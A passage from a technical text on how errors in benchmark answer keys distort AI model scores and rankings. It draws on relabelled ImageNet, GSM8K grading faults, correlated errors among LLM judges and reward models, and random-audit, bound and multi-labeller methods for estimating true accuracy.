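A comparison between two tests is often more reliable than either test's score. Menten and Lesaffre (2015), in *A general framework for comparative Bayesian meta-analysis of diagnostic studies*, simulated comparisons against an imperfect reference and found that the bias in the difference between two tests was fairly small in realistic settings. It was large only when one test's errors were strongly correlated with the reference's errors and the other's were not. Models A and B above differ in this way.

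Odds ratios were more sensitive to errors, and Menten and Lesaffre found substantial bias in them even when the errors were uncorrelated. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 98% and 96% on a two-class test with 5% wrong labels. The wrong labels shrink the accuracy gap only from 2 points to 1.8, but they reduce the ratio of the models' odds of being right from about 2.0 to 1.3.

### Why agreement alone cannot reveal the bias

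An evaluator with one model and one answer key sees only whether the two agree on each item. Suppose they agree on 900 of 1,000 items. Any of the following situations would produce that result.

| | η | s | c | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All labels are correct | 0% | – | – | 90% |
| The model is right on every mislabelled item | 10% | 0 | 1 | 100% |
| The model repeats every wrong label | 10% | 1 | 0 | 80% |

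In the second row, all 100 disagreements are errors in the key. In the third, they are all errors by the model, and the 900 agreements include another 100 items that both the model and the key get wrong. A larger benchmark would give a more precise estimate of the 90% agreement rate, but we still could not tell from it which row is correct.

The algebra leads to the same conclusion. If a₀ is the model's accuracy on correctly labelled items, then

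ã = (1 − η)a₀ + ηs

One observed number depends on three unknown ones, and c does not appear at all. A full table of the model's answers against the recorded labels contains more information, but not enough to determine the unknowns. With two classes, the table has three independent numbers, which depend on seven unknowns: the share of positive items, two error rates each for the model and the key, and the strength of the dependence in each class.

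An audit may estimate η, but that only limits true accuracy to between ã − η and ã + η. If a score is above the ceiling of 1 − η, s must be greater than zero. Lam and Stork derived upper and lower bounds on the true error rate when the labeller and the classifier are not independent.

Obradović (2022), in *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests*, worked out the narrowest possible limits on a medical test's true sensitivity and specificity. In one example, the reference has a sensitivity and specificity of 90%, and the new test agrees with it on 90% of patients, with the results evenly split between positive and negative. The new test's true sensitivity and specificity could then be anywhere from 80% to 100%, so it could be worse or better than the reference.

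Narrowing the range requires an assumption about how the errors are related. Obradović considers a "tendency to wrongly agree", meaning that when the reference is wrong, the new test is at least as likely to give the same wrong result as the right one (s ≥ c). If this holds for both infected and healthy patients, the range in the example shrinks to 80–90%.

The assumption has to come from knowledge of how the tests work. It is plausible for infected patients who take a rapid COVID-19 test and a laboratory PCR test, because both usually use swabs from the same part of the body and will miss the infection if there is no virus there. In the manufacturer's study of one rapid test, the test appeared to miss 15.4% of infections. Obradović estimated that it actually missed 20 to 23.9%, assuming that PCR misses 10% of infections and gives no false positives.

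For dental X-rays, Alkhattab and Bokhary argue that even the direction of the bias is unknown. A model might miss the same lesions that human readers miss, or it might detect some of them from features the readers do not use. A lesion that only the model detects would count as a false positive.

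## Evidence from relabelled benchmarks and machine judges

To measure the shared-error rate s and the recovery rate c, researchers need true labels, so they have to recheck the answer key. Rechecking every item takes a lot of work, so many audits use models to choose which items people review. An audit that covers only items where models disagree with the recorded label cannot find the errors that those models share with the key, so it tends to underestimate s.

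Complete relabelling avoids the problem. In *Hard or Mislabeled?*, Guo (2026) used two human relabellings of all 50,000 validation images in ImageNet, a collection of photographs sorted into 1,000 classes. For *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete*, Penquitt, Klees and colleagues (2026) had people mark every visible object in four object detection benchmarks.

Other audits checked only selected items. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) asked crowdworkers about labels that a trained model had flagged. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* by Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), two experts rechecked only the items on which a group of language models disagreed with the label. Both Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, and Land and Bikel looked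 for suspicious patterns in the marks of many models, such as strong models missing an item more often than weak ones.

| Benchmark | Items checked | Share found faulty |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | All images (Guo) | 11.1% |
| ImageNet | 5,440 images that a model flagged (Northcutt and colleagues) | 5.8% |
| CIFAR-10 (small images, ten classes) | All images (Guo) | 0.8% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | Items on which models disagreed (Truong and colleagues, from an earlier revision) | 8.8% |
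| BEGIN (dialogue) | Items whose label the language models rejected, from a sample of 160 (Nahum and colleagues) | 21.2% |
| PAWS (paraphrases) | As for BEGIN | 6.2% |
| COCO (objects in everyday scenes) | 600 images (Penquitt and colleagues) | 13.1% of objects unlabelled |
| KITTI (objects in street scenes) | 600 images (Penquitt and colleagues) | 41.5% of objects unlabelled |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | Flagged from models' marks only (Land and Bikel) | 4% |
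| RM-Bench, hard chat items | Flagged from models' marks only (Land and Bikel) | 32% |

These rates depend heavily on what counts as a fault. The KITTI figure includes objects in regions that the original annotators deliberately left out. The two complete relabellings of ImageNet disagree: the error rate is 15.7% in the second, but only 6.1% of the images have a wrong label according to both. Northcutt and colleagues' 5.8% is a lower limit. Experts later found problems with 16% of the images that the model had not flagged, which would bring the total close to 20%, but more than half of these problem images simply showed objects from two classes.

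### Classifiers that repeat ImageNet's errors

Northcutt and colleagues used a ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, to flag images for which it gave some other class a much higher probability than the recorded one. Five crowdworkers then saw each flagged image with two candidate labels, the recorded one and the ResNet-50's alternative, and said whether the image showed the first, the second, both or neither. For 1,428 images, a majority chose the alternative, which became the corrected label.

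The researchers scored 34 publicly available classifiers on these images, once with the recorded labels (s) and once with the corrected ones (c). PyTorch and Keras, the two libraries in the table, distribute pretrained models.

| Model | s | c | Rank on recorded labels | Rank on corrected labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NASNet-Large | 19.6% | 66.3% | 1 | 29 |
| ResNet-50 (Keras) | 14.9% | 66.8% | 9 | 28 |
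| ResNet-50 (PyTorch) | 13.5% | 73.7% | 20 | 2 |
| AlexNet | 11.1% | 59.0% | 31 | 34 |
| ResNet-18 | 6.5% | 82.4% | 34 | 1 |

NASNet, a large model, fell from first place to 29th, and the much smaller ResNet-18 rose from last to first. This reversal is partly arithmetic, because most of the models gave either the recorded label or the corrected one on 80 to 90% of the images. A model that matched the recorded label more often therefore had fewer images left on which it could match the corrected one.

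The ranking hardly changed on ImageNet as a whole. The 1,428 images are only 2.9% of the test images with a clear label, and c is far larger than s for every model. These errors lowered NASNet's score by 1.4 points and ResNet-18's by 2.2, by the identity ã − a = η(s − c). They exaggerated NASNet's lead over ResNet-18 by 0.9 points, which is small compared with the gap between the best and worst of the 34 models.

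Northcutt and colleagues warn that the models' ranking could change on noisier data, and report that ResNet-18 would overtake ResNet-50 if such images made up 9% of the test. Their own table suggests a much higher figure. ResNet-18 leads the PyTorch ResNet-50 by 8.7 points on the 1,428 images, but ResNet-50 leads by about 6 points on ImageNet as a whole. With those gaps, the two models would tie only if such images made up about 40% of the test.

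The paper offers two explanations for the larger models' higher s. Large models may fit the training data closely enough to learn its systematic labelling mistakes, which the test labels share. Developers may also have kept the designs that scored best on the recorded test labels, including the wrong ones. The experiment does not distinguish between these explanations.

### How the ResNet-50's choice of images affected the result

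An image could enter the corrected set only if the ResNet-50 predicted the class that people later confirmed. This favours models that behave like the ResNet-50. It also excludes images to which the ResNet-50 gave the same wrong label as the answer key, even if NASNet classified them correctly.

This selection seems to explain ResNet-18's result. The model was right on 82% of the mislabelled images, but its accuracy on ImageNet as a whole is about 70%. Mislabelled images are unlikely to be easier than ordinary ones, unless the selection picked images whose true class a similar model had already predicted.

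The PyTorch ResNet-50 came second on the corrected labels and the Keras one 28th, so similar architecture alone does not explain the ranking. The top 12 models were all from PyTorch. If the flagging model was too, similar training and image preparation could have mattered more than architecture. Northcutt and colleagues did not test for this, so the reversal is weak evidence that small models resist label errors better than large ones.

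The selection also missed many errors. In the expert review, 17.7% of the flagged images and 3.2% of the unflagged ones had a clear replacement label. The ResNet-50 left 89% of all images unflagged, so these rates imply that about 60% of the correctable errors were among them.

Guo's figures suggest that s is much higher there. One ResNet-50 disagreed with the recorded label on a quarter of ImageNet's images, and 28% of those labels were wrong. It must therefore have rejected the recorded label on about 63% of all mislabelled images and repeated it on the other 37%, compared with 13.5% in the table above. For a typical ImageNet classifier in Guo's study, s was 47%. If classifier errors and label errors were unrelated, s would be close to zero, because a wrong answer would rarely match a wrong label among 1,000 classes.

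Different definitions may explain some of this difference. Guo's mislabelled images include some that show no ImageNet class, and Northcutt and colleagues left such images out of the corrected set.

If s is 47%, c is at most 53%. With 11.1% of labels wrong, the classifier's score is then somewhere between 0.7 points too low and 5.2 points too high. The independence formula predicts that a model with 80% true accuracy would score almost 9 points too low. So c is not clearly larger than s on the fully relabelled ImageNet, although it was on the images that the ResNet-50 selected.

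### Benchmarks built from model failures

Makers of hard benchmarks often keep only the items that current models get wrong. A model is also marked wrong when it gives the right answer to a mislabelled item, so this filter collects label errors. Guo tested this by applying such filters to ImageNet's validation images. All 66 classifiers trained on ImageNet's labels missed the same 1,892 images. Of those with a clear relabelling, 61% had a wrong label, compared with 11.1% of all images.

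The increase arose because about 21% of mislabelled images passed the filter, compared with under 2% of correctly labelled ones. Only 11% of the images that passed were correctly labelled photographs of a single object that no model could name, which is what the maker of a hard benchmark wants.

Stricter filters left a larger share of images with wrong labels. When the filter kept only the images that a single ResNet-50 missed, 28% of them had wrong labels. This share grew by a factor of about 1.4 each time the number of remaining images halved. The pattern was similar on ImageNet-V2, a newer set of photographs collected in the same way, where 67% of the images that all 66 classifiers missed had wrong labels.

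The filter removes every image on which any of the filtering models gave the recorded label, so s is zero for these models on the resulting benchmark, and label errors can only lower their scores. On 71% of the remaining images, at least one of the 66 models had named a class that was present but received no credit.

Label errors also lower the scores of models that were not used to select the images. Guo tested 36 other models on 5,735 images that at least 50 of the 66 classifiers had missed. Their average accuracy was 22%, and about half of their errors were on mislabelled images. Their accuracy averaged 44% on the 444 images for which both relabellings confirmed the recorded class and found no other, so these images were still hard.

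ImageNet-A is an exception. It contains photographs that a ResNet-50 misclassified, but when one annotator rechecked 200 of them for Guo, only 10% of the 140 they could judge had wrong labels, which is no higher than in ImageNet as a whole. After the filtering, people had selected clear photographs of single objects, which probably removed many errors.

The model used in the filter could choose among only 200 classes. Guo replayed the filter on ImageNet images and found that 2.3% passed, and 24% of those had wrong labels. When the model could choose among all 1,000 classes, 6.9% passed, and 28% of those had wrong labels. Limiting the model to 200 classes removed many more images but did not make label errors more common among the rest.

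ImageNet-Hard comes closer to the general pattern. It consists of images that CLIP, a well-known model, could not classify correctly in any of 324 zoomed crops. About half of these images come from ImageNet, and 32% of that half have no correct label among their accepted answers.

The effect on scores depends on how the evaluator uses the new labels. If the evaluator accepts the relabelled classes in addition to the old ones, the score of the best of 103 models rises from 62.5% to 70.5%. This method gives credit for correct answers that were previously marked wrong, but it doesn't remove credit for wrong answers that were marked correct, so it can only raise scores.

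Strict scoring accepts only classes that are in the image. Guo applied it to the 87% of images that contain an ImageNet class, where the same model's score rose only from 64.3% to 65.3%. The model gained about 9.3 points because 26% of the answers the original key had marked wrong were now counted as right, and lost about 8.4 points because 13% of those marked right were now counted as wrong. The gains and losses almost cancelled, so c was only slightly higher than s. Some of the gains came from images with several objects, where the recorded label was also correct.

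Strict scoring barely changed the ranking either. The rank correlation (Kendall's τ) between the old and new rankings was 0.93, and no model in the top ten moved by more than two places. This would be expected if s − c was similar for all the models.

Guo lists Humanity's Last Exam among the benchmarks whose questions leading models had to fail, but did not measure its label errors. All of Guo's measurements come from tests with images.

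### Faults that penalise correct answers

GSM8K is a set of school mathematics problems. Truong and colleagues report that DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, ranked third from last on it before the benchmark's revision and second afterwards. Strong models score close together on an easy test, so a few items can move a model many places, and the change in rank does not show how many points DeepSeek-R1 gained.

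Truong and colleagues' method assumes that all the questions on a test measure one ability, so a model that answers one question correctly should be more likely to answer the others correctly. The method flags questions whose marks correlate weakly or negatively with the marks on other questions. Experts reviewed the 50 most suspicious questions in each of nine benchmarks and confirmed faults in up to 84% of them.

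People checked the first 100 questions in GSM8K and judged about 30 invalid. About 28 of these had a grading problem, one was ambiguous, and only one had a wrong answer key. For one question, the grading program accepted "$7" but rejected "$7.00". The program also took the last number in a model's reply as its answer, even when that number was a figure repeated from the question.

A grader that rejects correct answers because of their format can only take marks away, so c dominates completely. A wrong key applies to every model, but this grader penalises only the models that write "$7.00". The error rate η therefore varies between models, and no correction based on a single value of η can put them in the right order. The published breakdown does not show which faults had held DeepSeek-R1 back, so the model's rise is poor evidence that wrong keys in particular penalise strong models.

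Some audits can find only label errors that penalise models. Nahum and colleagues combined four language models' answers to yes-or-no questions about whether one text is factually consistent with another. Experts rechecked an item only if the combined answer differed from the recorded label. Since there were only two options, the combined answer was correct on every label error they found, so its c was 1 and its s was 0 on those errors.

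On the dialogue dataset BEGIN, the combined answer agreed with 65.6% of the recorded labels. The experts found that 21.2% of the labels were wrong, and correcting them raises the combined answer's accuracy to 86.8%. Any items that the models and the original annotators both got wrong would still count as correct, so the true accuracy could be lower. Nahum and colleagues conclude that many apparent model mistakes are label errors. Their data support this for the items the experts reviewed, but cannot show that label errors lower the score overall.

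In object detection, most of the errors that Penquitt and colleagues found were unlabelled objects, and wrong classes were rare. When a detector finds an unlabelled object, the benchmark counts it as a false alarm. As shown earlier, these missing labels limit precision, so a perfect detector would have a precision of about 87% on COCO.

However, detectors probably miss many of the same objects. Of the 16,219 labels missing from COCO, 2,685 were for objects at least 40 pixels tall whose class most annotators agreed on. Most of the others were for objects that were small or hard to identify. When the key and the detector both miss an object, the error does not show up in the score, so s may be large for these objects. Penquitt and colleagues found that the new labels changed scores noticeably but left the order of the detectors largely the same.

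### A reward model that agrees with wrong labels

Land and Bikel found a case in which s clearly dominates. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 items from seven benchmarks. Some test factual knowledge, and others test whether a model can pick which of several responses a person would prefer. For each item, they compared two curves relating a model's general ability to its chance of matching the recorded label. One curve approaches 100% for the strongest models, and the other falls to zero. If the falling curve fits better, stronger models match the recorded label less often, so the label may be wrong.

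This method flagged 874 items. There were too many items for people to review, so a strong language model judged them instead. It rated 81% of the flagged items as mislabelled or subjective, compared with 3% of the unflagged items. At that rate, the more than 18,000 unflagged items would include about 550 faulty ones, or roughly four in ten of all faulty items.

Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B was the outlier mentioned earlier. On the preference benchmarks, this reward model agreed with 78% of the flagged labels, compared with 38% for its peers. In a comparison between two responses, these values of s imply a c of 22% for Skywork and 62% for the others. If 10% of the labels were wrong in this way, Skywork's score would be 5.6 points too high and the others' 2.4 points too low, giving Skywork a false advantage of 8 points.

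The absolute rates are probably not typical of all label errors, because the method finds errors that strong models reject and misses errors that those models repeat. The comparison between Skywork and its peers is more informative, because all of them were scored on the same flagged items.

The cause of the high agreement remains unclear. Skywork's training data included 40 million comparisons from public datasets, which may overlap with the benchmarks. Its developers may also have tuned it to do well on these tests, or it may have learned the same shortcuts as the rules that produced the labels. In one RM-Bench item, both responses give the correct angle of a triangle, but the key marks the short paragraph as better than the numbered steps. A model could match such labels by scoring short answers higher, without having seen the benchmark. On the factual benchmarks, none of the reward models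 agreed with wrong labels unusually often.

### Wrong answers that language models share

If a language model supplies the answer key, the shared-error rate depends on how often other models make the same mistakes. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured this in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, using the published answers of 71 models to about 14,000 MMLU questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the three wrong options would give 33%. On a leaderboard with 349 models and mostly ten-option questions, the average was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

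The overlap also occurs between models from different companies. Once accuracy is accounted for, sharing a developer added only about 2 percentage points to the agreement on the first leaderboard and 7 on the second. More accurate models agreed more often when they were wrong, even if they came from different companies and had different architectures.

Errors in MMLU's answer key may account for some of this agreement. If two models both give the true answer to a mislabelled question, the study counts it as a shared mistake. About 6.5% of MMLU's questions contain errors. Suppose two models are both marked wrong on 15% of the questions and agree on 60% of these. If both gave the true answer to half of the questions with errors, those would make up about a fifth of the questions both are marked wrong on, and the models would agree on only 49% of the rest. The effect is larger for more accurate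 models because they make fewer real mistakes, so it may also partly explain why agreement rises with accuracy.

Kim and colleagues then used single models as judges, with each judge's answers as the answer key. This overestimated the accuracy of models less accurate than the judge, especially those from the same company, and underestimated the accuracy of better models. The identity explains both effects. For example, a judge might be wrong on 15% of the questions, and other models might choose its wrong answer on 60% of the questions that both get wrong.

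| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy where the judge is right | 80% | 95% |
| c (accuracy where the judge is wrong) | 25% | 60% |
| s (share of the judge's errors repeated) | 45% | 24% |
| True accuracy | 71.8% | 89.8% |
| Accuracy according to the judge | 74.8% | 84.4% |

The judge shrinks the gap between the two models from 18 points to less than 10, because it overrates the weaker model (s > c) and underrates the stronger one (c > s). The two biases cancel when a model correctly answers 37.5% of the questions the judge gets wrong. This figure would be 25% if wrong answers coincided only by chance, so shared mistakes widen the range of models that a judge overrates.

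### Judges that err together

Evaluators often ask several judges and accept the majority verdict. This removes errors only if the judges make different ones. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim tested this in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) using RewardBench 2, where a judge picks the better of two responses. Three leading models from different companies, GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, were each right on 91 to 93% of 400 pairs. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56.

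If three judges each erred independently on 8% of the pairs, their majority would be wrong on 1.8%. The actual majority was wrong on 6.7%, so voting removed few of the errors. Using judges from different companies did not help. The average correlation was 0.42 between leading models from different companies and 0.40 between three models from Google's Gemini family.

Hossain and colleagues also tested ten weaker judges, made from five smaller open models with two prompts each, and found that their errors were less correlated, with an average correlation of 0.21. At that correlation, ten judges estimate an average error rate about as precisely as 3.5 independent judges would. Counting every vote as separate evidence therefore overstates certainty. In 28% of simulated comparisons on one part of the benchmark, a test that counted every vote separately found a significant difference between two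 sets of responses, while a test that counted each item once did not.

Wrong labels could explain much of the correlation between the leading judges' errors. Suppose three judges err independently on 4% of the pairs, and 5% of the recorded labels are wrong. On nearly all the mislabelled pairs, all three judges would give the correct answer and be marked wrong. Each judge would appear 91.4% accurate, and their apparent errors would have a correlation of 0.51, close to the observed values. An error rate of 5% in the labels is plausible, since Land and Bikel's method flagged about 10% of the items in RewardBench 2.

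Hossain and colleagues checked for label noise by reversing up to 10% of the labels at random, which raised the correlation among the ten smaller judges only from 0.208 to 0.226. But that check reveals little about the leading judges. For judges that err independently on a third of the pairs, 5% wrong labels would create a correlation of only about 0.02, because the judges' own errors greatly outnumber the wrong labels.

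The same explanation is less convincing for PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset about safe responses. The three leading judges agreed with its labels only 71% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.60. About a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong for wrong labels alone to produce these figures. It seems more likely that the judges make the same real errors, or share a view of what is safe that differs from the annotators'.

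Different kinds of judge can make the same mistakes. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) compared two "decision models", Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with language-model judges from OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek on benchmarks with human ratings. Decision models give a probability for each permitted answer without writing any text. On seven sets of items rated on a scale, the researchers took each decision model's 12 most confident errors and checked whether the three language models made the same ones.

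The language models gave the same wrong rating as Jev in 242 of 252 verdicts, or 96%. If their errors had been independent of Jev's, the match rate would have been about 50%, even allowing for how often each judge chose that rating on similar items. For the Decider, the figures were 86.5% and 48%. More expensive models from the same three companies matched Jev's errors almost as often, at 95%.

If Jev's verdicts were the answer key, s would be far larger than c on these items, and other models would get credit for repeating Jev's mistakes. But Jev's most confident errors are an extreme sample. Across all of Jev's errors on the seven sets, the language models repeated its rating 9 to 34 percentage points more often than expected under independence.

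The human ratings are also uncertain. Several people had rated each of 72 of Jev's most confident errors, and they disagreed with one another on 62. On some of these, the models may have given a better answer than the raters or followed a different convention. Jev and the language models gave lower ratings than people on six of the seven sets, perhaps because the raters followed rules that the judges' instructions did not contain.

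## Estimating true scores when errors may be correlated

An observed score is off by η(s − c), and an evaluator who has only the answer key knows neither s nor c. Correcting the score therefore requires new labels, assumptions about how the errors are related, or both. Methods with weaker assumptions tend to give wider ranges or need more labels.

### Bounds

As shown earlier, an evaluator who knows only the label error rate η can place true accuracy within η of observed accuracy, and can trust one model's lead over another only if it exceeds 2η. The observed score can narrow the first range, because correcting labels can raise accuracy only on items marked wrong. If 5% of the labels are wrong, a model that scores 97% has a true accuracy between 92% and 100%, since only 3% of its answers were marked wrong.

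Comparing two models' answers item by item can narrow the range of possible true gaps between their scores. When both models give the same answer to an item, they are either both right or both wrong, whatever the true label is. The true gap therefore depends only on the items where their answers differ, and it can't exceed the share of such items. Suppose model A scores 90%, model B scores 88% and 6% of the labels are wrong. Based on η alone, A's true lead could be from −10 to +14 points. If the models' answers differ on only 5% of the items, the range shrinks to −5 to +5 points.

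This limits the size of a reversal but cannot rule one out. If A matches the key and B does not on 3% of the items, the key could be wrong and B right on all of them.

Evaluators sometimes have no answer key, only verdicts from several language models. In *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts*, Chen, Rambachan and Tamer (2026) proved that the share of correct answers could then be anything from 0 to 100%, even with unlimited data. The models might vote the same way on correct and incorrect answers, in which case every share of correct answers would produce the same votes. Assuming that correct answers receive at least as many favourable votes as incorrect ones doesn't help, because the votes could still be equal.

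Outside evidence about the models' accuracy does help. Suppose that a judge accepts at least a share Se of correct answers, rejects at least a share Sp of wrong ones, and accepts a share P of all answers. Then

(P + Sp − 1)/Sp ≤ a ≤ P/Se

The upper limit holds because the accepted correct answers, at least a·Se of the total, cannot outnumber all accepted answers. The lower limit holds because the judge accepts at most all the correct answers and a share 1 − Sp of the wrong ones. The judge in the earlier example accepted 69% of answers. If its sensitivity is at least 0.9 and its specificity at least 0.8, true accuracy is between 61% and 77%. The Rogan–Gladen correction, which treats these minimums as the exact rates, gives 70%.

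A second judge narrows the range if its own range excludes part of the first judge's. If the second judge accepts 75% of the same answers, with minimum rates of 0.95 and 0.7, its range is 64% to 79%, and the two judges together give 64% to 77%. The combined range holds however strongly the judges' errors are correlated, but it requires separate records for each judge, because a vote count does not show which judge cast which vote. Chen and colleagues applied such limits to three language models that labelled toxic comments. The range was about half as wide when they used each model's own limits as when they used vote counts.

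### A random audit

A more precise method is to measure the marking errors directly. The evaluator draws a random sample of items and asks qualified people to relabel them. The marking error on each item is +1 if the model repeated a wrong label, −1 if it gave the true answer to a mislabelled item, and 0 otherwise. The evaluator then subtracts the sample's average marking error from the observed score to estimate true accuracy. This is the difference estimator again, with the recorded mark in place of the judge's verdict.

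Suppose a model scores 88%, and reviewers find 18 wrong labels among 300 randomly chosen items. The model repeated 9 of them, recovered the true answer on 5 and gave another wrong answer on 4. The average marking error is (9 − 5)/300, or 1.3 percentage points, so the correction is −1.3 points and the estimate is 86.7%. The standard error comes from the variance of the marking errors:

√{[14/300 − (4/300)²]/300} = 1.2 points

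The 95% interval runs from about 84.2% to 89.1%. The independence formula for a four-option test with 6% wrong labels would raise the score to 93.5%. The audit doesn't require assumptions about how the model's errors relate to errors in the answer key, because it measures the result of that relationship.

Discarding the old labels and scoring the model only on the 300 relabelled items would be less precise, with a standard error of about 2.0 points. Matching the audit's precision would take about 750 relabelled items. If the benchmark has only 1,000 items and the target is accuracy on those items, the audit's standard error falls to 1.0 point, because reviewers have checked 30% of the benchmark.

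The reviewers should see neither the recorded label nor any model's answer. Seeing the recorded label may lead them to accept a tempting wrong answer, which the model is especially likely to have given too. If they overlooked 6 of the 9 shared errors but found all the others, the correction would be +0.7 points instead of −1.3. Seeing the model's answer might likewise lead them to accept its mistakes. The item itself can still mislead blind reviewers, so the audit removes bias only to the extent that the new labels are correct.

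The best split of 300 reviews would be about 240 items where the model agrees with the key and 60 where it disagrees, with each group weighted by its share of the benchmark. Errors are more common among the disagreements. In the sample, the model was right and the key wrong in 5 of the 36 disagreements, whereas only 9 of the 264 agreements were shared errors. But agreements make up 88% of the benchmark, so uncertainty about them matters more. Even the best split would reduce the standard error only from 1.24 to 1.16 points.

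### Auditing two models together

To compare two models, the evaluator should use the same relabelled items for both and subtract one model's marking error from the other's on each item. Suppose model B scores 87%, one point behind A. On the 18 mislabelled items, the two models gave these answers:

| A's answer | B's answer | Items | A's marking error minus B's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded wrong label | Recorded wrong label | 6 | 0 |
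| Recorded wrong label | True answer | 3 | +2 |
| True answer | True answer | 5 | 0 |
| Other wrong answer | True answer | 1 | +1 |
| Other wrong answer | Other wrong answer | 3 | 0 |

The differences add up to 7, so the key inflates A's lead by 7/300, or 2.3 points. The corrected gap is −1.3 points, with a standard error of 1.2, so the models' order is uncertain. Two separate audits of 300 items each would give a standard error of about 1.8, because they would not cancel the errors that both models share.

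If only the gap matters, reviewers can skip every item where the models gave the same answer. Suppose A and B answer 10% of a large benchmark differently. Sampling 300 of those items and multiplying the average score difference by 0.1 would reduce the standard error from 1.2 to about 0.4 points. On a benchmark of 3,000 items, the 300 reviews would cover every item where the answers differ and give the exact gap. But this shortcut does not measure either model's accuracy, and each new pair of models will differ on its own set of items.

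### Why reviewing only disagreements with the key is biased

Many benchmark revisions take a different shortcut: reviewers check only the items where a model disagrees with the key. They can restore marks the model deserved, but they never find the marks it gained by matching a wrong label. The table applies the rates from the audit to a benchmark of 1,000 items.

| | Items | Original marks | Marks after reviewing disagreements | Correct marks |
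|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct label, model right | 850 | 850 | 850 | 850 |
| Correct label, model wrong | 90 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong label, model repeats it | 30 | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Wrong label, model gives the true answer | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 |
| Wrong label, model gives another wrong answer | 13 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000 | 880 | 897 | 867 |

The original score was 1.3 points too high, and the reviewed score is 3 points too high, even though every change the reviewers made was correct. In general, the review changes the bias from η(s − c) to ηs. It can only raise the score, and it brings the score closer to the truth only if c is more than twice s. When two models are compared, the remaining bias favours the one that repeats more of the key's errors.

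Medical researchers call this practice discrepant resolution. They retest patients when a new test and an older one disagree, then use the retest to revise the results. In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity from the discrepant cases alone, even if the retest is always right. Researchers must also retest at least some patients on whom the two tests agree. *A review of methods for the analysis of diagnostic tests* (Fanshawe, Nicholson and colleagues, 2024) describes a related problem. When patients receive a second test only after certain results on the first, estimates that ignore this selection are generally biased.

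Some studies still follow this practice. *Multicenter evaluation of the multiplex polymerase chain reaction QIAstat-Dx Meningitis/Encephalitis Panel*, a study of a test for brain infections, investigated 62 discrepant results and reported that positive agreement improved to 95.3%. By contrast, *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* reports similar investigations but leaves the original performance figures unchanged. This gives readers the information about individual errors without using it to compute a biased score.

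Error detectors that rely on model responses, including the audits with item response theory, also tend to miss errors that most models repeat. Suppose a detector finds 90% of the label errors where the model in the table gave the true answer, but only 10% of those where the model repeated the error. Correcting the flagged labels would raise the score to about 89.2%, even further from the true 86.7%. Such detectors are useful for repairing labels with less manual checking, but estimating a score also requires checking a random sample of the unflagged items.

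### Putting limits on a judge's error rates

Human labels are often too scarce for a precise audit. In *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026) try to get more from a small set of labels by restricting the judge's error rates to a plausible range. Their method uses both human and judge verdicts on a few answers, plus judge verdicts alone on many more. Within that range, it estimates accuracy and the judge's sensitivity and specificity by maximum likelihood.

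The limits come from the human labels. In the earlier sample of 200 answers, the judge accepted 131 of 146 correct answers and rejected 42 of 54 wrong ones. The method first treats every error rate as equally likely, then updates on these counts and keeps the middle 75% of the resulting distribution. The limits are about 0.86 to 0.92 for sensitivity and about 0.70 to 0.83 for specificity.

Without limits on the judge's error rates, maximum likelihood has the same large-sample variance as PPI++. Part of the uncertainty is that a high acceptance rate in the pool could mean either that the answers are good or that the judge is lenient. Assuming limits on the judge's leniency makes the pool more informative about accuracy. In the example with a true accuracy of 70%, 200 human labels and 10,000 judged answers, knowing the judge's error rates exactly would reduce the standard error from 2.4 to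 about 0.65 points.

A wrong value can easily cancel this gain. If the evaluator fixed the sensitivity at 0.93 when it was really 0.90, the estimate would be nearly 3 points too low, and judging more answers would not remove the bias. Intervals are safer than fixed values, but the gain is smaller. On toxic comments and a dataset of unsafe responses, Shen and colleagues reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9% compared with existing methods, or roughly 5% in the typical error. Grouping the answers by the judge's confidence and estimating error rates for each group reduced the mean squared error by up to about 30%, mainly when labels were scarce.

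The theory covers fixed values rather than intervals, and it does not account for using the same human labels both to set the limits and to estimate accuracy. Like PPI, the method treats the human labels as correct, so any bias in them carries over into its estimates.

### Several imperfect labellers

If nobody can supply reliable labels, another approach is to infer error rates from the pattern of agreement among several imperfect labellers. Dawid and Skene proposed such a method in 1979. It assumes that the labellers err independently given the true label, so knowing that one has misread an item does not make it more likely that another has.

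A simple case shows why three labellers are enough. Suppose there are two classes and each labeller is equally accurate on both. Let q be twice a labeller's accuracy minus 1, so that guessing gives 0 and perfect labelling gives 1. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, and under independence this gives

2 × agreement₁₂ − 1 = q₁q₂

Three labellers provide three such equations for three unknowns, so

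q₁² = (q₁q₂)(q₁q₃)/(q₂q₃)

If the first and second labellers agree on 74% of items, the first and third on 66%, and the second and third on 62%, the products q₁q₂, q₁q₃ and q₂q₃ are 0.48, 0.32 and 0.24. Then q₁² is 0.64, and the first labeller's accuracy is 90%. The other two labellers' accuracies are 80% and 70%. The calculation uses no true labels, but it assumes that the labellers do better than guessing, because reversing every label would produce the same agreement rates.

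If accuracy differs between the classes, three labellers still suffice. Their labels can form eight patterns, which give seven independent proportions for seven unknowns: the share of positive items and two error rates for each labeller. In 1980, Hui and Walter showed that two medical tests can be enough if researchers apply them in two populations with different disease rates and each test's error rates are the same in both.

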